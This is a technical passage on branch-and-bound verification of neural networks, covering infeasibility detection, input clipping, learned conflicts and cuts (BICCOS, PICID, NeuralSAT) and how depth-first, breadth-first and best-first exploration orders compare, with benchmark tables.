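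Checking splits in pairs can miss a contradiction among three of them. The conditions x1 ≥ 1, x2 ≥ 1 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1 have no common solution, although any two of them do. A verifier can find such contradictions by using each split to tighten other bounds until a lower bound exceeds the matching upper bound. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) describes a bound-tightening loop in Marabou that stops as soon as it derives a contradiction. Marabou's constraints include the condition that the property fails, so a contradiction can mean either that the subproblem is empty or that all its inputs are safe. Marabou can close the subproblem in both cases.

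### Clipping the input box

Zhou and colleagues use the split constraints to tighten the bounds on the inputs. For each linear constraint and input, their relaxed clipping sets all other inputs to the values that make the constraint easiest to satisfy, then solves for the limit on that input. For example, if x2 is at least 1, the constraint x1 + x2 ≤ 1 limits x1 to at most 0. If x1 must also be at least 1, the input box is empty. For one constraint, computing the smallest box that contains all points still allowed takes time proportional to the number of inputs.

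With several constraints, their standard version applies each one to the same starting box in parallel and then combines the results. This can delay the discovery of a contradiction. On the open leaf, *s* ≥ 0 alone does not shrink the box, and *s* ≤ −1 only lowers the upper limit of each input from 2 to 1. Because a box fits a diagonal constraint poorly, repeating the step shrinks the range of each input gradually, from [−2, 1] to [−1, 1], [−1, 0] and [0, 0], and the range becomes empty in the fifth round.

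Complete clipping keeps the constraint itself and uses it to tighten the bounds of individual neurons. After the split that makes *a* active, it computes the largest value of −*s* − 1 subject to *s* ≥ 0. This value is −1, so *b* is inactive and needs no split. With a single constraint, the calculation has one multiplier, and the verifier can find its best value exactly by sorting the points where the slope of the bound changes, which takes O(*n* log *n*) time for *n* inputs. With several constraints, the verifier adjusts one multiplier at a time, which gives a valid bound but not always the tightest one.

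This fills a gap in Wang and colleagues' search, which normally computes the hidden neurons' bounds once at the root and then updates only the bounds of the neurons it splits. In the running example, such a search still treats *b* as undecided after fixing *a*, and may split *b*. Recomputing every bound at every node would avoid this but is slow. For a network with about 6,200 hidden neurons, Zhou and colleagues report that full recomputation takes 10 seconds per subproblem, while evaluating stored linear bounds on the clipped box takes 0.3 seconds.

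Clipping also works when the verifier splits input ranges, even though halving a range never creates a contradiction. The constraint then comes from the linear lower bound on the margin. Wherever that bound is positive, the property is already proved, so the verifier can discard those inputs. For property B, the triangle relaxation gives a margin of at least −*s*/8, so only inputs with *s* ≥ 0 still need work. This constraint does not shrink the full box, but if the verifier first splits x1 at 0, then on the half with x1 ≤ 0 the constraint requires x2 ≥ 0, which removes half of the remaining inputs there. Zhou and colleagues therefore clip after splitting, a change they call reordering.

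The methods were tested on three competition benchmarks that use input splits: control problems (lsnc), aircraft collision-avoidance networks (acasxu) and networks for computer systems (nn4sys). The times cover all instances that each version verified.

| Version | lsnc subproblems | lsnc time | acasxu subproblems | acasxu time | nn4sys subproblems | nn4sys time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, no clipping | 142.3 million | 115 s | 7.15 million | 281 s | 4.44 million | 1,581 s |
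| Relaxed clipping | 92.4 million | 99 s | 3.12 million | 151 s | 2.69 million | 1,194 s |
| Relaxed, with reordering | 66.4 million | 98 s | 2.56 million | 150 s | 2.30 million | 1,166 s |
| Complete clipping | 5.3 million | 84 s | 1.53 million | 169 s | 2.14 million | 2,846 s |

Complete clipping cut the number of subproblems by 96.3%, 78.6% and 51.8%, but on lsnc it saved only about a quarter of the time, and on nn4sys it was much slower than no clipping. The times without clipping appear to come from the 2024 competition report and may have been measured on different hardware, so the comparison between the clipping versions is more reliable. The reductions in subproblems come from tighter bounds and from removing inputs already proved safe, so they do not measure how many subproblems were infeasible.

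On harder problems, clipping can determine whether the verifier finishes at all. For one drone controller, α,β-CROWN without clipping failed to finish in three days. It finished in 58 hours with relaxed clipping, after 2.63 billion subproblems, and in 22 hours with complete clipping, after 1.11 billion. With a larger input region, it finished only with complete clipping.

The gains were smaller with ReLU splits, which can contradict each other. On the same hardware, adding clipping to Wang and colleagues' method raised the number of verified instances from 119 to 126 on a CIFAR-100 benchmark and from 135 to 140 on a benchmark with larger images.

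### When to test for infeasibility

A complete verifier needs to test for contradictions only at fully split leaves, but waiting that long can waste a lot of computation. If two splits near the root contradict each other and 18 other ReLUs are undecided, the search may generate 262,144 fully split leaves below them, all empty. A single check after the second split would avoid this.

Bunel and colleagues' verifier takes the opposite approach and solves a linear program at every node. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, it averaged 2,855 seconds on the deepest network and timed out on 54% of the properties. Their verifier, which relies on bound propagation and rarely solves a linear program, averaged 82 seconds and timed out on 1.6%, even though it explored about four times as many branches. It also had the advantage of a GPU, but it was still significantly faster when both verifiers ran on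 one CPU core.

Xu and colleagues propose calling the linear program when further splitting no longer improves the bounds or when every neuron is fixed. Their pseudocode instead checks all subproblems once the frontier reaches a set size, 12,000 subproblems in the experiments. If a subproblem is infeasible or safe, the verifier checks its parent next, and if the parent is also infeasible or safe, it discards everything below the parent. This can recover some of the work lost by testing late. But the size trigger cannot replace the check at fully split leaves. With 13 or fewer undecided ReLUs there are at most 8,192 leaves, so the frontier never reaches 12,000 and an infeasible leaf could stay open forever.

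On large networks the check at fully split leaves rarely matters because, as Wang and colleagues observe, most runs finish or time out before the verifier has split every undecided neuron. Tests that are fast enough to run at every node affect the running time more. Multipliers add little computation to the bounds that the verifier computes anyway, and Zhou and colleagues recommend always applying relaxed clipping. They apply complete clipping to only a limited number of neurons when many are undecided, choosing those whose tighter bounds seem most likely to raise the bound on the margin.

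## Using one closed subproblem to close others

Ordinary branch and bound discards a closed subproblem without recording why it closed, even though the reason often holds elsewhere in the tree. In the running example, *a* and *b* can never both be active, whatever other neurons the verifier has split.

A conflict is a set of ReLU states that cannot occur together in any counterexample. Either no input produces all of these states, or every input that does is safe. For property A, each leaf of the tree gives a conflict:

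- *a* inactive (safe, since *y* ≥ −3)
- *a* active and *b* inactive (safe, since *y* ≥ −4)
- *a* active and *b* active (contradictory)

Negating a conflict gives a clause, a condition that every counterexample must satisfy. If no counterexample has neurons *a* and *b* both active, the clause is "*a* is inactive or *b* is inactive". A verifier can apply this clause to any subproblem without computing a bound. If the subproblem's splits include every state in the conflict, the verifier closes the subproblem. If they include every state but one, the verifier fixes the remaining neuron in the opposite state.

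Two conflicts that differ only in the state of one neuron combine into a shorter conflict without that neuron, because the neuron must be in one state or the other. For property A, *a* active conflicts with both states of *b*, so "*a* active" is a conflict by itself. "*a* inactive" is also a conflict, so no counterexample exists and the property holds. For property B, the region with *a* active and *b* inactive is not safe, so only two of the three conflicts remain. Together they rule out every other region, and the violating corner (2, 2) lies in the one that is left.

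### Why the full path is not enough

The simplest conflict records every split on the path to the closed subproblem, but it never closes another subproblem in the same tree. Any other branch separates from that path at some split, where the two take opposite states of the same neuron, so the other branch already satisfies the conflict clause. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025) start from this observation in developing their method, BICCOS, in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*.

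Suppose the running example had a third neuron *c* with input x1 − x2 that adds nothing to *y*, and a poor branching rule split it first. The verifier proves property A in the half with *c* active, using a linear program for the contradictory leaf, then repeats the same work in the half with *c* inactive, producing a tree with 11 nodes. The full-path conflicts from the first half all include "*c* active", so they don't apply in the second. Removing "*c* active" leaves the three conflicts listed above, which together rule out every combination of *a* and *b*. The verifier can then close the second half as soon as it finishes the first, which reduces the tree to 7 nodes.

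Removing a state from a conflict doubles the number of combinations the conflict excludes. With 20 undecided ReLUs, there are about a million combinations. A conflict of 15 states excludes 32 of them, while a conflict of two states excludes a quarter.

Full-path conflicts can still help in a different search tree. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) uses this in the verifier NeuralSAT. When the search seems stuck, NeuralSAT undoes all its splits but keeps the learned clauses, then restarts with the splits in a different order. The paper reports that clause learning and restarts together let NeuralSAT verify 53% more problems on one difficult benchmark.

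### Finding the splits that matter

NeuralSAT is modelled on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers and, like them, has two parts. One part chooses a state for each ReLU and keeps track of the clauses, as a SAT solver does for true/false variables. The other checks whether the network can violate the property with its ReLUs in the chosen states.

This design makes it easy to trace the reasons for a deduction. Suppose the verifier splits neuron *a*, deduces that *b* is inactive in the branch where *a* is active, and then closes that subproblem for property A. Because the state of *b* follows from that of *a*, the verifier can learn the conflict "*a* active" instead of one that involves both neurons. This takes almost no extra computation, because the verifier only has to remember why it fixed each neuron.

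Tracing helps when a few early splits account for many closed subproblems. *DeepCDCL* (2024) compares another clause-learning verifier with Marabou and shows both search trees for one robustness question. Marabou explored 179 states and closed 90 paths, while DeepCDCL explored 17 states and closed 5, and its conflicts involved only one or two states each. This is a single example, but across 45 networks DeepCDCL also proved 47 more properties than Marabou. Its advantage was smaller on false properties, where it found counterexamples for only two more.

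A proof that a subproblem contains no counterexample gives more detailed reasons for closing it. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) adds clause learning to Marabou by reading the Farkas certificates that Marabou already produces. Each certificate relies on bounds on the network's variables, and PICID checks where each bound came from. It ignores bounds from the original question and adds a state to the conflict for each bound that came from a split. If Marabou deduced the bound, PICID reads the proof of that deduction in the same way, and continues until it has traced every bound to a split or the original question.

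For the leaf with *a*, *b* and *c* all active, the multipliers are 1, 1 and 0, so the conflict leaves out *c*. PICID also discards the deduced bounds that aren't needed for the contradiction before following the rest. This step comes from *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), which developed it to reduce the memory and checking time that proofs require.

Isac and colleagues compared PICID with a version of Marabou that writes proofs in the same format but learns no clauses:

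| Benchmark | Proved, Marabou | Proved, PICID | Refuted, Marabou | Refuted, PICID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 82 | 95 | 40 | 42 |
| Control certificates | 7 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Sentence classifiers | 202 | 246 | 578 | 620 |
| Digit classifiers | 165 | 209 | 36 | 25 |

On average, PICID was 2.3 to 5 times as fast on true properties, depending on the benchmark. On false properties it was 0.66 to 2.9 times as fast, and it refuted 11 fewer properties of the digit classifiers. Conflicts only exclude regions without counterexamples, so they help less when the verifier could have found a counterexample without excluding those regions. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clause learning, because PICID also combines Marabou's branching rule with one from SAT solvers.

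NeuralSAT and PICID both learn clauses, but NeuralSAT proved 135 of the aircraft properties, compared with 95 for PICID. Isac and colleagues attribute the difference to NeuralSAT's faster bounding methods, whose results are harder to prove in detail.

Learning also makes a wrongly closed subproblem more dangerous, since a false conflict can close other subproblems that contain counterexamples. PICID gave one wrong "holds" verdict, and two of its other proofs failed an independent check. Isac and colleagues suspect that numerical instability caused the wrong verdict and do not trace it to a learned clause. PICID had marked the unproved steps in its proof of that verdict, which narrows down where the error could be.

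### Dropping splits and testing again

Verifiers based on bound propagation don't normally produce such proofs, but they can drop some splits and recompute the bound. If the bound is still positive, the remaining splits form a shorter conflict. Each attempt takes at least one extra bound computation.

BICCOS uses two measures to choose which splits to drop. The first is the multiplier that *Beta-CROWN* attaches to each split constraint, and BICCOS keeps every split with a positive multiplier. A split with a multiplier of 0 may still be necessary, because it also removes the relaxation error of the neuron it splits. BICCOS therefore also records how much the lower bound rose when the search added each split. Among splits with a multiplier of 0, it drops those in the lower half when ranked by this increase.

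The procedure can repeat until the bound no longer closes the subproblem, but in their experiments Zhou and colleagues allowed only one round per conflict and stopped shortening after the first 40 iterations of the search. Early conflicts can affect more of the search, and they come from shorter paths. For the same reasons, BICCOS explores shallow subproblems first.

### Clauses and linear cuts

A clause has no effect until the search has fixed all but one of its neurons. Bound-propagation verifiers can use the same conflict earlier by turning it into a cut, a linear inequality that tightens the relaxation without removing any counterexample.

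As in Venus, let δ be 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. If a conflict consists of *p* active neurons and some inactive ones, the cut is

(sum of δ over the active neurons) − (sum of δ over the inactive neurons) ≤ *p* − 1.

Only the forbidden combination breaks this inequality. For *a* and *b* both active, it gives Venus's constraint δ_a + δ_b ≤ 1.

In the relaxation, δ can take any value between 0 and 1, and the interval bounds become *a* ≤ 4δ_a and *b* ≤ 3δ_b. Without the cut, both δs can be 1, so the bound is *y* ≥ −7, as before. The cut limits 4δ_a + 3δ_b to at most 4, which raises the bound to *y* ≥ −4. A verifier that already had the conflict could therefore prove property A at the root. The clause alone would leave the root's bound at −7 and would help only after a split on *a* or *b*.

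The length of a conflict matters even more when it is used as a cut. A cut from ten active neurons still allows every δ to equal 0.9, so it barely restricts the relaxation, whereas a cut from two prevents both δs from exceeding 0.5. Zhou and colleagues prove that removing states from a conflict always gives a strictly stronger cut.

Each cut needs its own multiplier, which the verifier optimises along with those for the splits. A clause takes less computation to apply because the verifier only compares it with the current ReLU states. BICCOS limits the computation that cuts require by keeping one shared set for all subproblems. When a split fixes some of the δs in a cut, BICCOS accounts for them in the bound calculation instead of rewriting the cut for each subproblem.

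An earlier method, GCP-CROWN, takes its cuts from a general mixed-integer solver. On cifar100 and tinyimagenet, the two largest benchmarks in the table below, that solver produced no cuts, while the basic version of BICCOS found over a hundred per problem. The table compares the basic version of BICCOS with the same verifier without cuts. The percentages are the shares of problems proved, and the averages cover only problems that each version proved by searching.

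| Benchmark | Proved, no cuts | Proved, BICCOS | Subproblems, no cuts | Subproblems, BICCOS | Cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0% | 76.5% | 3,145 | 3,331 | 113 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 45.5% | 47.5% | 63,810 | 18,614 | 169 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix-4 | 51.0% | 55.0% | 1,566 | 26,609 | 154 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.5% | 52.0% | 18,106 | 9,804 | 163 |
| cifar100 (2024) | 59.5% | 62.5% | 1,886 | 1,465 | 129 |
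| tinyimagenet (2024) | 67.5% | 70.0% | 907 | 903 | 135 |

BICCOS consistently proves more properties. On the MNIST network, it proved every property that attacks had not already shown to be false. The subproblem counts are harder to interpret. For CNN-A-Mix-4, the average count rose by a factor of 17, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the network's complexity. It may also have risen because BICCOS proved additional, harder problems that the other average leaves out. On tinyimagenet, the average time fell from 28.9 to 13.9 seconds with almost no change in the number of subproblems, so closing more of the tree does not explain the speedup.

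BICCOS can also build several shallow trees before the main search, so that conflicts from one tree can tighten bounds in the others. It then continues with only the tree it has expanded most often. Compared with the basic version, this option proved more properties on two of ten benchmarks and fewer on four, although Zhou and colleagues describe its benefit as significant.

### Reusing conflicts for a changed question

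Users often run a verifier on a series of similar queries about one network. For example, they can find the largest safe change to an image by binary search over the perturbation size ε. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reuses the conflicts from earlier queries instead of starting from scratch each time.

A conflict remains valid for a new question if the network is the same, the new input region lies inside the old one, and every output that violates the new property also violates the old one. Any counterexample to the new question is then also a counterexample to the old one, so it cannot have the combination of states that the conflict rules out. Conflicts learned for property B therefore apply to property A, since an output that is at most −5 is also at most −3.5. Conflicts learned for property A may not apply to property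 B. For example, *a* active with *b* inactive is a conflict for property A, but that region contains the counterexamples to property B.

This condition is sufficient but not always necessary. Contradictions don't depend on the property, so a verifier that recorded which conflicts were pure contradictions could keep them when only the property changed.

In the binary search over ε, a question can inherit conflicts only from questions with a larger ε. Elsaleh and colleagues added this inheritance to Marabou. When the bounds at a node are inconclusive, Marabou gives the current ReLU states to a SAT solver that holds the inherited conflicts as clauses. The solver either finds a contradiction, which closes the node, or returns any further ReLU states that follow.

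The verifier stores the full, unshortened path for each conflict. These conflicts can still be useful because it builds a new tree for each question and can reuse conflicts from earlier trees. The SAT solver can also combine them. If an earlier search closed both children of a node, their two conflicts together exclude the parent. Repeating this step up the tree lets the verifier close an entire finished subtree at its top node.

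The experiments covered three tasks. The "uses" column counts the nodes that inherited conflicts closed and the states that they fixed.

| Task | Without reuse | With reuse | Conflicts per task | Uses per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest safe ε, digit images | 315.6 s | 233.5 s | 107.4 | 8.2 |
| Splitting the input region, spacecraft docking | 84.1 s | 43.9 s | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Explaining a traffic-sign classification | 848.5 pixels | 844.2 pixels | 92.1 | 2.3 |

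In the docking task, Marabou halves the input region whenever it runs out of time, then reuses the conflicts from the unfinished attempt in both halves. The test includes only the 491 questions that needed at least one such split. It excludes another 189 that needed none, because reuse could not affect them. In the first task, Marabou finished 185 of 1,000 images within the time limit with reuse, compared with 160 without it.

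The explanation task is to find a small set of pixels that determines the network's answer, so the table gives the size of the set instead of the time. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced any conflicts to inherit, and even for those the final improvement was about 0.5%. The search without reuse was sometimes slightly ahead for about the first 20 seconds, which Elsaleh and colleagues attribute to the time spent recording conflicts when reuse is on.

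Most stored conflicts are never used. The first task had one use for every 13 conflicts, and the third had one for every 40. Elsaleh and colleagues save some storage by skipping a new conflict if a shorter stored one already implies it. They suggest that shorter conflicts might be more effective and make the SAT checks faster, but finding them would take more analysis.

### Lemmas from trial splits

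A verifier can also use results from splits that it only tries out. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) chooses a neuron to split by simulating the split for several candidates and computing bounds on both sides. These bounds can fix other neurons as active or inactive. Suppose a neuron's input lies between −1 and 3, and a trial split of another neuron narrows this to between 0.2 and 3 on one side and between 0.5 and 2 on the other. Every network input falls on one of the two sides, so the first neuron's input is at least 0.2 and the neuron must be active. The verifier can keep this result, called a lemma, even if it then splits a different neuron from the one it tried.

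Davis and colleagues tested the lemmas in Marabou. On a benchmark of networks for computer systems, Marabou solved 80 of the 120 problems in each configuration. The average time was 127.1 seconds with the ordinary branching rule, 147.6 with lookahead but no lemmas, and 114.9 with both, so lookahead gave a modest speedup only when combined with the lemmas. On another benchmark, Marabou solved 47 problems with or without the lemmas, and the average time was 3.7 seconds with them and 3.3 without.

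They left the lemmas out of α,β-CROWN, arguing that the lemmas would be unsound there because its bounds can become looser after a split. However, looser bounds are still valid, so a trial split might fail to improve a bound but could not fix a neuron in the wrong state.

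## Depth-first, breadth-first and best-first exploration

After every split, the verifier must choose which open subproblem to work on next. The three standard exploration orders differ in how they store the frontier:

- Depth-first search keeps a stack and takes the subproblem it added most recently.
- Breadth-first search keeps a first-in-first-out queue and takes the subproblem that has waited longest.
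- Best-first search keeps a priority queue and takes the subproblem with the lowest lower bound.

The name "best-first" comes from optimisation, where the region with the lowest bound is the most promising place to look for the minimum. In verification, the region with the lowest bound is the subproblem furthest from being proved, so "worst-first" would be an equally accurate name.

### One tree in three orders

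In the made-up tree below, each number is a lower bound on the margin. The verifier bounds children as soon as it creates them and stores only those with negative bounds. The property is true, so the search ends when the frontier is empty.

```
R  -9
|-- A  -4
|   |-- C  -3    both children close
|   `-- D  -1    both children close
`-- B  -8
    |-- E  -6    both children close
    `-- F  +1    closed
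```

All three orders must split R, A, B, C, D and E. The table shows which subproblem each order splits at each step, followed by the global lower bound, which is the lowest bound left in the frontier. Depth-first and breadth-first search both take the upper of two siblings first.

| Step | Depth-first | Breadth-first | Best-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R, −8 | R, −8 | R, −8 |
| 2 | A, −8 | A, −8 | B, −6 |
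| 3 | C, −8 | B, −6 | E, −4 |
| 4 | D, −8 | C, −6 | A, −3 |
| 5 | B, −6 | D, −6 | C, −1 |
| 6 | E, finished | E, finished | D, finished |

Depth-first search has A above B in its stack and then puts C and D above B too, so it doesn't reach B until it has finished everything under A. The global bound stays at −8 for four steps. Breadth-first search finishes each level before starting the next. Best-first search explores B first and then E, because E's bound of −6 is lower than A's −4.

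The depth-first result depends on which sibling goes on top of the stack. If B were above A, the search would split R, B and E first and reach a global bound of −4 after three steps, as best-first search does. A depth-first verifier therefore also needs a rule for which child to enter first.

### Raising the global lower bound

The global lower bound can rise only when the verifier splits the subproblem with the lowest bound, no matter how much local progress it makes by splitting others.

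Best-first search reaches any given global bound in the fewest possible splits. To raise the bound above −6, for example, any search order must split R, B and E, since each has a bound of −6 or lower. Best-first search splits only these three, because one of them always has the lowest bound in the frontier until all three are split. This holds if the branching rule builds the same tree in every order and each child keeps its parent's bound if its own computed bound is lower.

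This matters if the run is cut short. Suppose the property in the example is that some output stays above 10, so the margin is the output minus 10. After three steps, best-first search has proved that the output is at least 6, while depth-first search has proved only that it is at least 2. Neither bound shows whether the property holds, but 6 may be enough for a user who can accept a weaker guarantee. A negative bound on the margin is less useful in a robustness question, because it limits how far the correct label can fall behind another label but doesn't rule out a misclassification.

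The global bound is also useful when the user wants the minimum itself. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* shows how to use α,β-CROWN to plan a sequence of control inputs, each between −5 and 5, with the lowest total cost. If the best sequence found so far costs 12 and the global lower bound is 10, no other sequence can lower the cost by more than 2. Best-first search suits this task because it never splits a subproblem whose lower bound is above the true minimum. It always splits the open subproblem with the lowest bound, and until it finds the minimum, the subproblem containing that minimum stays open with a bound no higher than the minimum. Depth-first search may split subproblems with higher bounds before it finds a solution good enough to discard them.

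Researchers can also use the global bound to compare runs that don't finish. In *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022) counted how many subproblems two versions of their verifier, MN-BaB, needed to prove the same lower bound. The target was 0 if both versions certified the property, and otherwise the smaller of their two final bounds. Adding constraints that link several neurons reduced this count by two to three orders of magnitude on two residual networks. The comparison is only fair if both versions use the same exploration order, because a depth-first run can close thousands of subproblems while its global bound stays where it was after the first split.

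### What depth-first search gains

Depth-first search quickly reaches subproblems in which most ReLUs are fixed. If no subproblem closes along the way, it needs 10 splits to create its first subproblem at depth 10. Breadth-first search needs 512, because it must split all 511 subproblems at depths 0 to 8 before it splits one at depth 9.

When few ReLUs remain undecided, the network is nearly linear and the relaxation has little error. A negative bound is then more likely to reflect a real violation, and the input that minimizes the relaxation is a good candidate for a counterexample. According to Bunel and colleagues, Planet returns a counterexample only once it has assigned a state to every ReLU, so it has to reach the bottom of the tree to find one. With 20 undecided ReLUs and no early closures, a breadth-first version of Planet would need 524,288 splits to create its first complete assignment.

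Depth-first search can also reuse the solver's state, because a child differs from its parent by only one split constraint. The lookahead procedure of Davis and colleagues does this on a small scale when it tries out splits before choosing one. It saves the solver's state, applies a split, updates the bounds and goes one level deeper, then restores the saved state before trying the other side. Best-first search may instead jump between distant parts of the tree. If two subproblems are at depth 20 and their paths separate at depth 2, moving from one to the other means removing 18 split constraints and adding 18 others.

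How much time this saves depends on the bounding method. Bunel and colleagues found that when they used linear programs to bound every hidden neuron, building a new model for each subproblem, layer by layer, was faster. This method leaves little solver state to reuse. When they used bounds that took less computation for the hidden neurons, keeping a single model and updating its constraints worked better, and they did this with best-first search.

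Their timings don't isolate the benefit either. On 20 aircraft collision-avoidance properties, Reluplex averaged 0.30 seconds per subproblem and three of their own methods averaged between 1.69 and 2.11 seconds, but those three spent extra time recomputing the hidden neurons' bounds with linear programs.

Verifiers based on bound propagation can keep some of the same advantage whatever order they explore subproblems in. Ferrari and colleagues' MN-BaB doesn't recompute neuron bounds in the layers up to and including the one a split affects, because the split leaves them unchanged. A verifier can store such bounds with each open subproblem and reuse them later, although this takes more memory.

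The main risk of depth-first search is a bad early choice. If the first child it enters has a large subtree with no counterexamples, the search must finish that subtree before it explores the other child. With input splits, the tree also has no maximum depth, so the search could keep halving the region around an input whose margin is exactly 0 and never reach a clear violation in the other half of the input region.

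### What breadth-first search gains

Breadth-first search avoids this trap because every open subproblem eventually reaches the front of the queue, so one difficult region cannot hold up the others indefinitely. By the end of each level, it has also split the weakest subproblem on that level, which usually raises the global bound.

It doesn't need bounds to choose the next subproblem, so it suits the version of the loop that Ren and colleagues present, where children enter the queue before the verifier bounds them. Best-first search could still rank such children by their parent's bound, but siblings would always tie.

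However, breadth-first search ignores the bounds. In the example tree, it splits D (bound −1) before E (bound −6). It also takes a long time to reach deep subproblems, and its frontier can grow to the size of a whole level.

### When the lowest bound belongs to an empty region

A subproblem can have a low bound because the real margin is low or because the relaxation is loose. Best-first search does not distinguish between these cases, and property B is an example of how this can go wrong.

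Property B requires *y* > −3.5, and the input (2, 2) violates it. After two splits with interval bounds, two subproblems are open. Both have *a* active:

- With *b* active, interval bounds allow *a* = 4 and *b* = −*s* − 1 = 3 at the same time, so the bound is *y* ≥ −7, a margin of −3.5. The split constraints contradict each other, so the subproblem contains no inputs.
- With *b* inactive, the bound is *y* ≥ −4, a margin of −0.5. This subproblem contains (2, 2).

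Best-first search picks the empty subproblem first because its bound is lower. That subproblem has no ReLU left to split, so the verifier has to solve a linear program to find out that it is empty before moving on to the subproblem with the counterexample. Breadth-first search would pick whichever of the two it created first, and depth-first search would pick whichever is on top of the stack, so either might have found the counterexample without solving this linear program.

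Here the mistake wastes just one linear program, but it can waste many more in a larger network. Suppose 18 other ReLUs are undecided and splitting them never raises the bounds in the empty region above the bound of the subproblem with the counterexample. Best-first search could then make 262,143 splits in the empty region before it explores that subproblem.

The verifier can reduce this risk in two ways. It can detect contradictions early, for example with the multipliers of Wang and colleagues, and close the empty subproblem instead of giving it priority. It can also look for counterexamples in every child as soon as it creates that child. One method that Bunel and colleagues use is to run the real network at the input that minimizes the relaxation. In the subproblem with *b* inactive, *y* is −*s*, so that input is (2, 2), and the search stops before the order matters. Their other method,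 trying random inputs, would be less reliable here because the violating triangle covers only 1/64 of that subproblem.

For property A, picking the empty subproblem first does no harm. The property is true, so the verifier has to close that subproblem eventually.

### Diving and then returning to the weakest bound

A hybrid order can combine the strengths of depth-first and best-first search. The verifier splits the open subproblem with the lowest bound, then continues with one child and stores the other. This is called a dive. When the current subproblem closes, the verifier starts another dive from the open subproblem with the lowest bound.

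In the example tree, a hybrid that always enters the upper child begins by splitting R, A and C. Both children of C close, which ends the dive. Depth-first search would now move to D, the nearest open subproblem. The hybrid instead returns to B, because B has the lowest bound, −8. It then splits E, leaving D for last. After five steps, the hybrid's global bound is −1, compared with −6 for depth-first search.

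General mixed-integer solvers commonly combine depth-first dives with best-first selection. A dive can reuse solver state and may find a good solution early, while returning to the node with the lowest bound raises the global bound. In verification, a counterexample corresponds to a good solution.

The designer still has to decide which child a dive enters and how long it may continue. The child with the higher bound is more likely to close quickly, while the child with the lower bound may be more likely to contain a violation. A depth limit prevents one dive from using up all the time, which is especially important with input splits. NeuralSAT's restarts are another way to leave an unproductive path.

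### Which orders verifiers use

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes classic branch and bound as exploring subproblems in a naive "first come, first served" order. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) likewise argues that subproblems should have different priorities. Both papers propose orders that favour subproblems likely to contain counterexamples.

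Bunel and colleagues brought earlier verifiers together under the branch-and-bound framework. Their algorithm chooses the next subproblem with a function named pick_out, which they note could use several rules. An earlier paper by Bunel and colleagues also left the choice open and suggested using the results of previous bound computations. Their own implementation does this by taking the subproblem with the lowest bound, so it is a best-first search.

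Later descriptions also leave the exploration order open. *Neural Network Branch-and-Bound for Neural Network Verification* (Jaeckle, Lu and Kumar, 2021) reuses pick_out without tying it to one order, and the general algorithm in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) selects a branch without specifying an order.

Bunel and colleagues found no specific search strategy in ReluVal or Neurify, two verifiers from 2018 that simply go through all the subproblems. This is close to "first come, first served", but a verifier without priorities could be using a stack or a queue, and only a queue handles subproblems in the order they arrive.

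The table lists what these papers specify. MIPplanet is a baseline by Bunel and colleagues that passes the whole verification problem to the mixed-integer solver Gurobi.

| Verifier | Exploration order |
|---|---|
| ReluVal, Neurify | Goes through all subproblems without priorities |
| Reluplex | Left to its SMT core, apparently without priorities |
| Planet | Goes through the remaining subproblems without priorities |
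| Bunel and colleagues' own methods | Best-first |
| MIPplanet | Chosen by Gurobi |
| MN-BaB | Not specified |
| α,β-CROWN with input splits | Stack, in batches |

Marabou and NeuralSAT follow the design of SMT solvers. A standard solver of this kind extends one partial assignment of ReLU states until it reaches a contradiction, then backtracks and tries another state. This is a depth-first search, although restarts interrupt it and a parallel version can work on several paths at once.

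The tutorial's pseudocode for input splits in α,β-CROWN removes up to a fixed number of subproblems from the top of a stack, bounds them together and pushes the children of the unproved ones onto the stack. With a batch size of one, this is depth-first search. But a GPU can process tens of thousands of subproblems at a time. When all open subproblems fit into one batch, the verifier processes them all in each round and moves through the tree level by level, as breadth-first search does. The stack affects the order only when there are more open subproblems than the batch can hold. Wang and colleagues also process a batch of subproblems in each round when splitting on ReLUs, but batching alone doesn't determine the order.

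Batching makes best-first search less exact too. In Jaeckle and colleagues' parallel algorithm, the verifier calls pick_out several times before it bounds any of the new children. If it takes the two subproblems with the lowest bounds each time in the example tree, it splits A and B together in the second round. Ordinary best-first search would have split E before A, but E doesn't exist until the verifier has split B.

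The stack also affects the order in which the verifier checks properties that join several conditions with "and". α,β-CROWN puts each condition on the stack as a separate subproblem. In a robustness question with nine wrong labels and a batch size of one, the verifier would have to finish the proof for the top label before starting the next. If the only possible misclassification involved the bottom label, the search would reach it last. Best-first search would start with the label whose bound is lowest, while a large enough batch would cover all nine in the first round.

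Bunel and colleagues used best-first search in all of their methods, so comparisons among those methods show only the effect of branching and bounding. Their strongest method on the collision-avoidance networks solved 98.4% of the properties within an hour, while Reluplex solved 79.3% in two hours, but that success is not evidence that best-first search is better than the other orders. Another comparison is between Planet and one of their methods, reluBaB, which did much better with the same branching rule and type of relaxation. Bunel and colleagues attribute this to rebuilding the relaxation after each split. The two verifiers also used different exploration orders and linear programming solvers, so the result doesn't show how much the order contributed.

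## When exploration order changes the amount of work

In the previous section's example tree, depth-first, breadth-first and best-first search all split the same six subproblems and bounded the same 13. More generally, if a property is true, a plain branch-and-bound search computes the same bounds in any order. The order can change how many bounds the search computes only if the property is false, or if the verifier carries information from one part of the tree to another.

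### Why every order visits the same subproblems

The claim for true properties rests on five premises:

- The pruning threshold stays at 0.
- The lower bound of a subproblem depends only on the split constraints on its own path.
- The neuron that the branching rule picks also depends only on that path.
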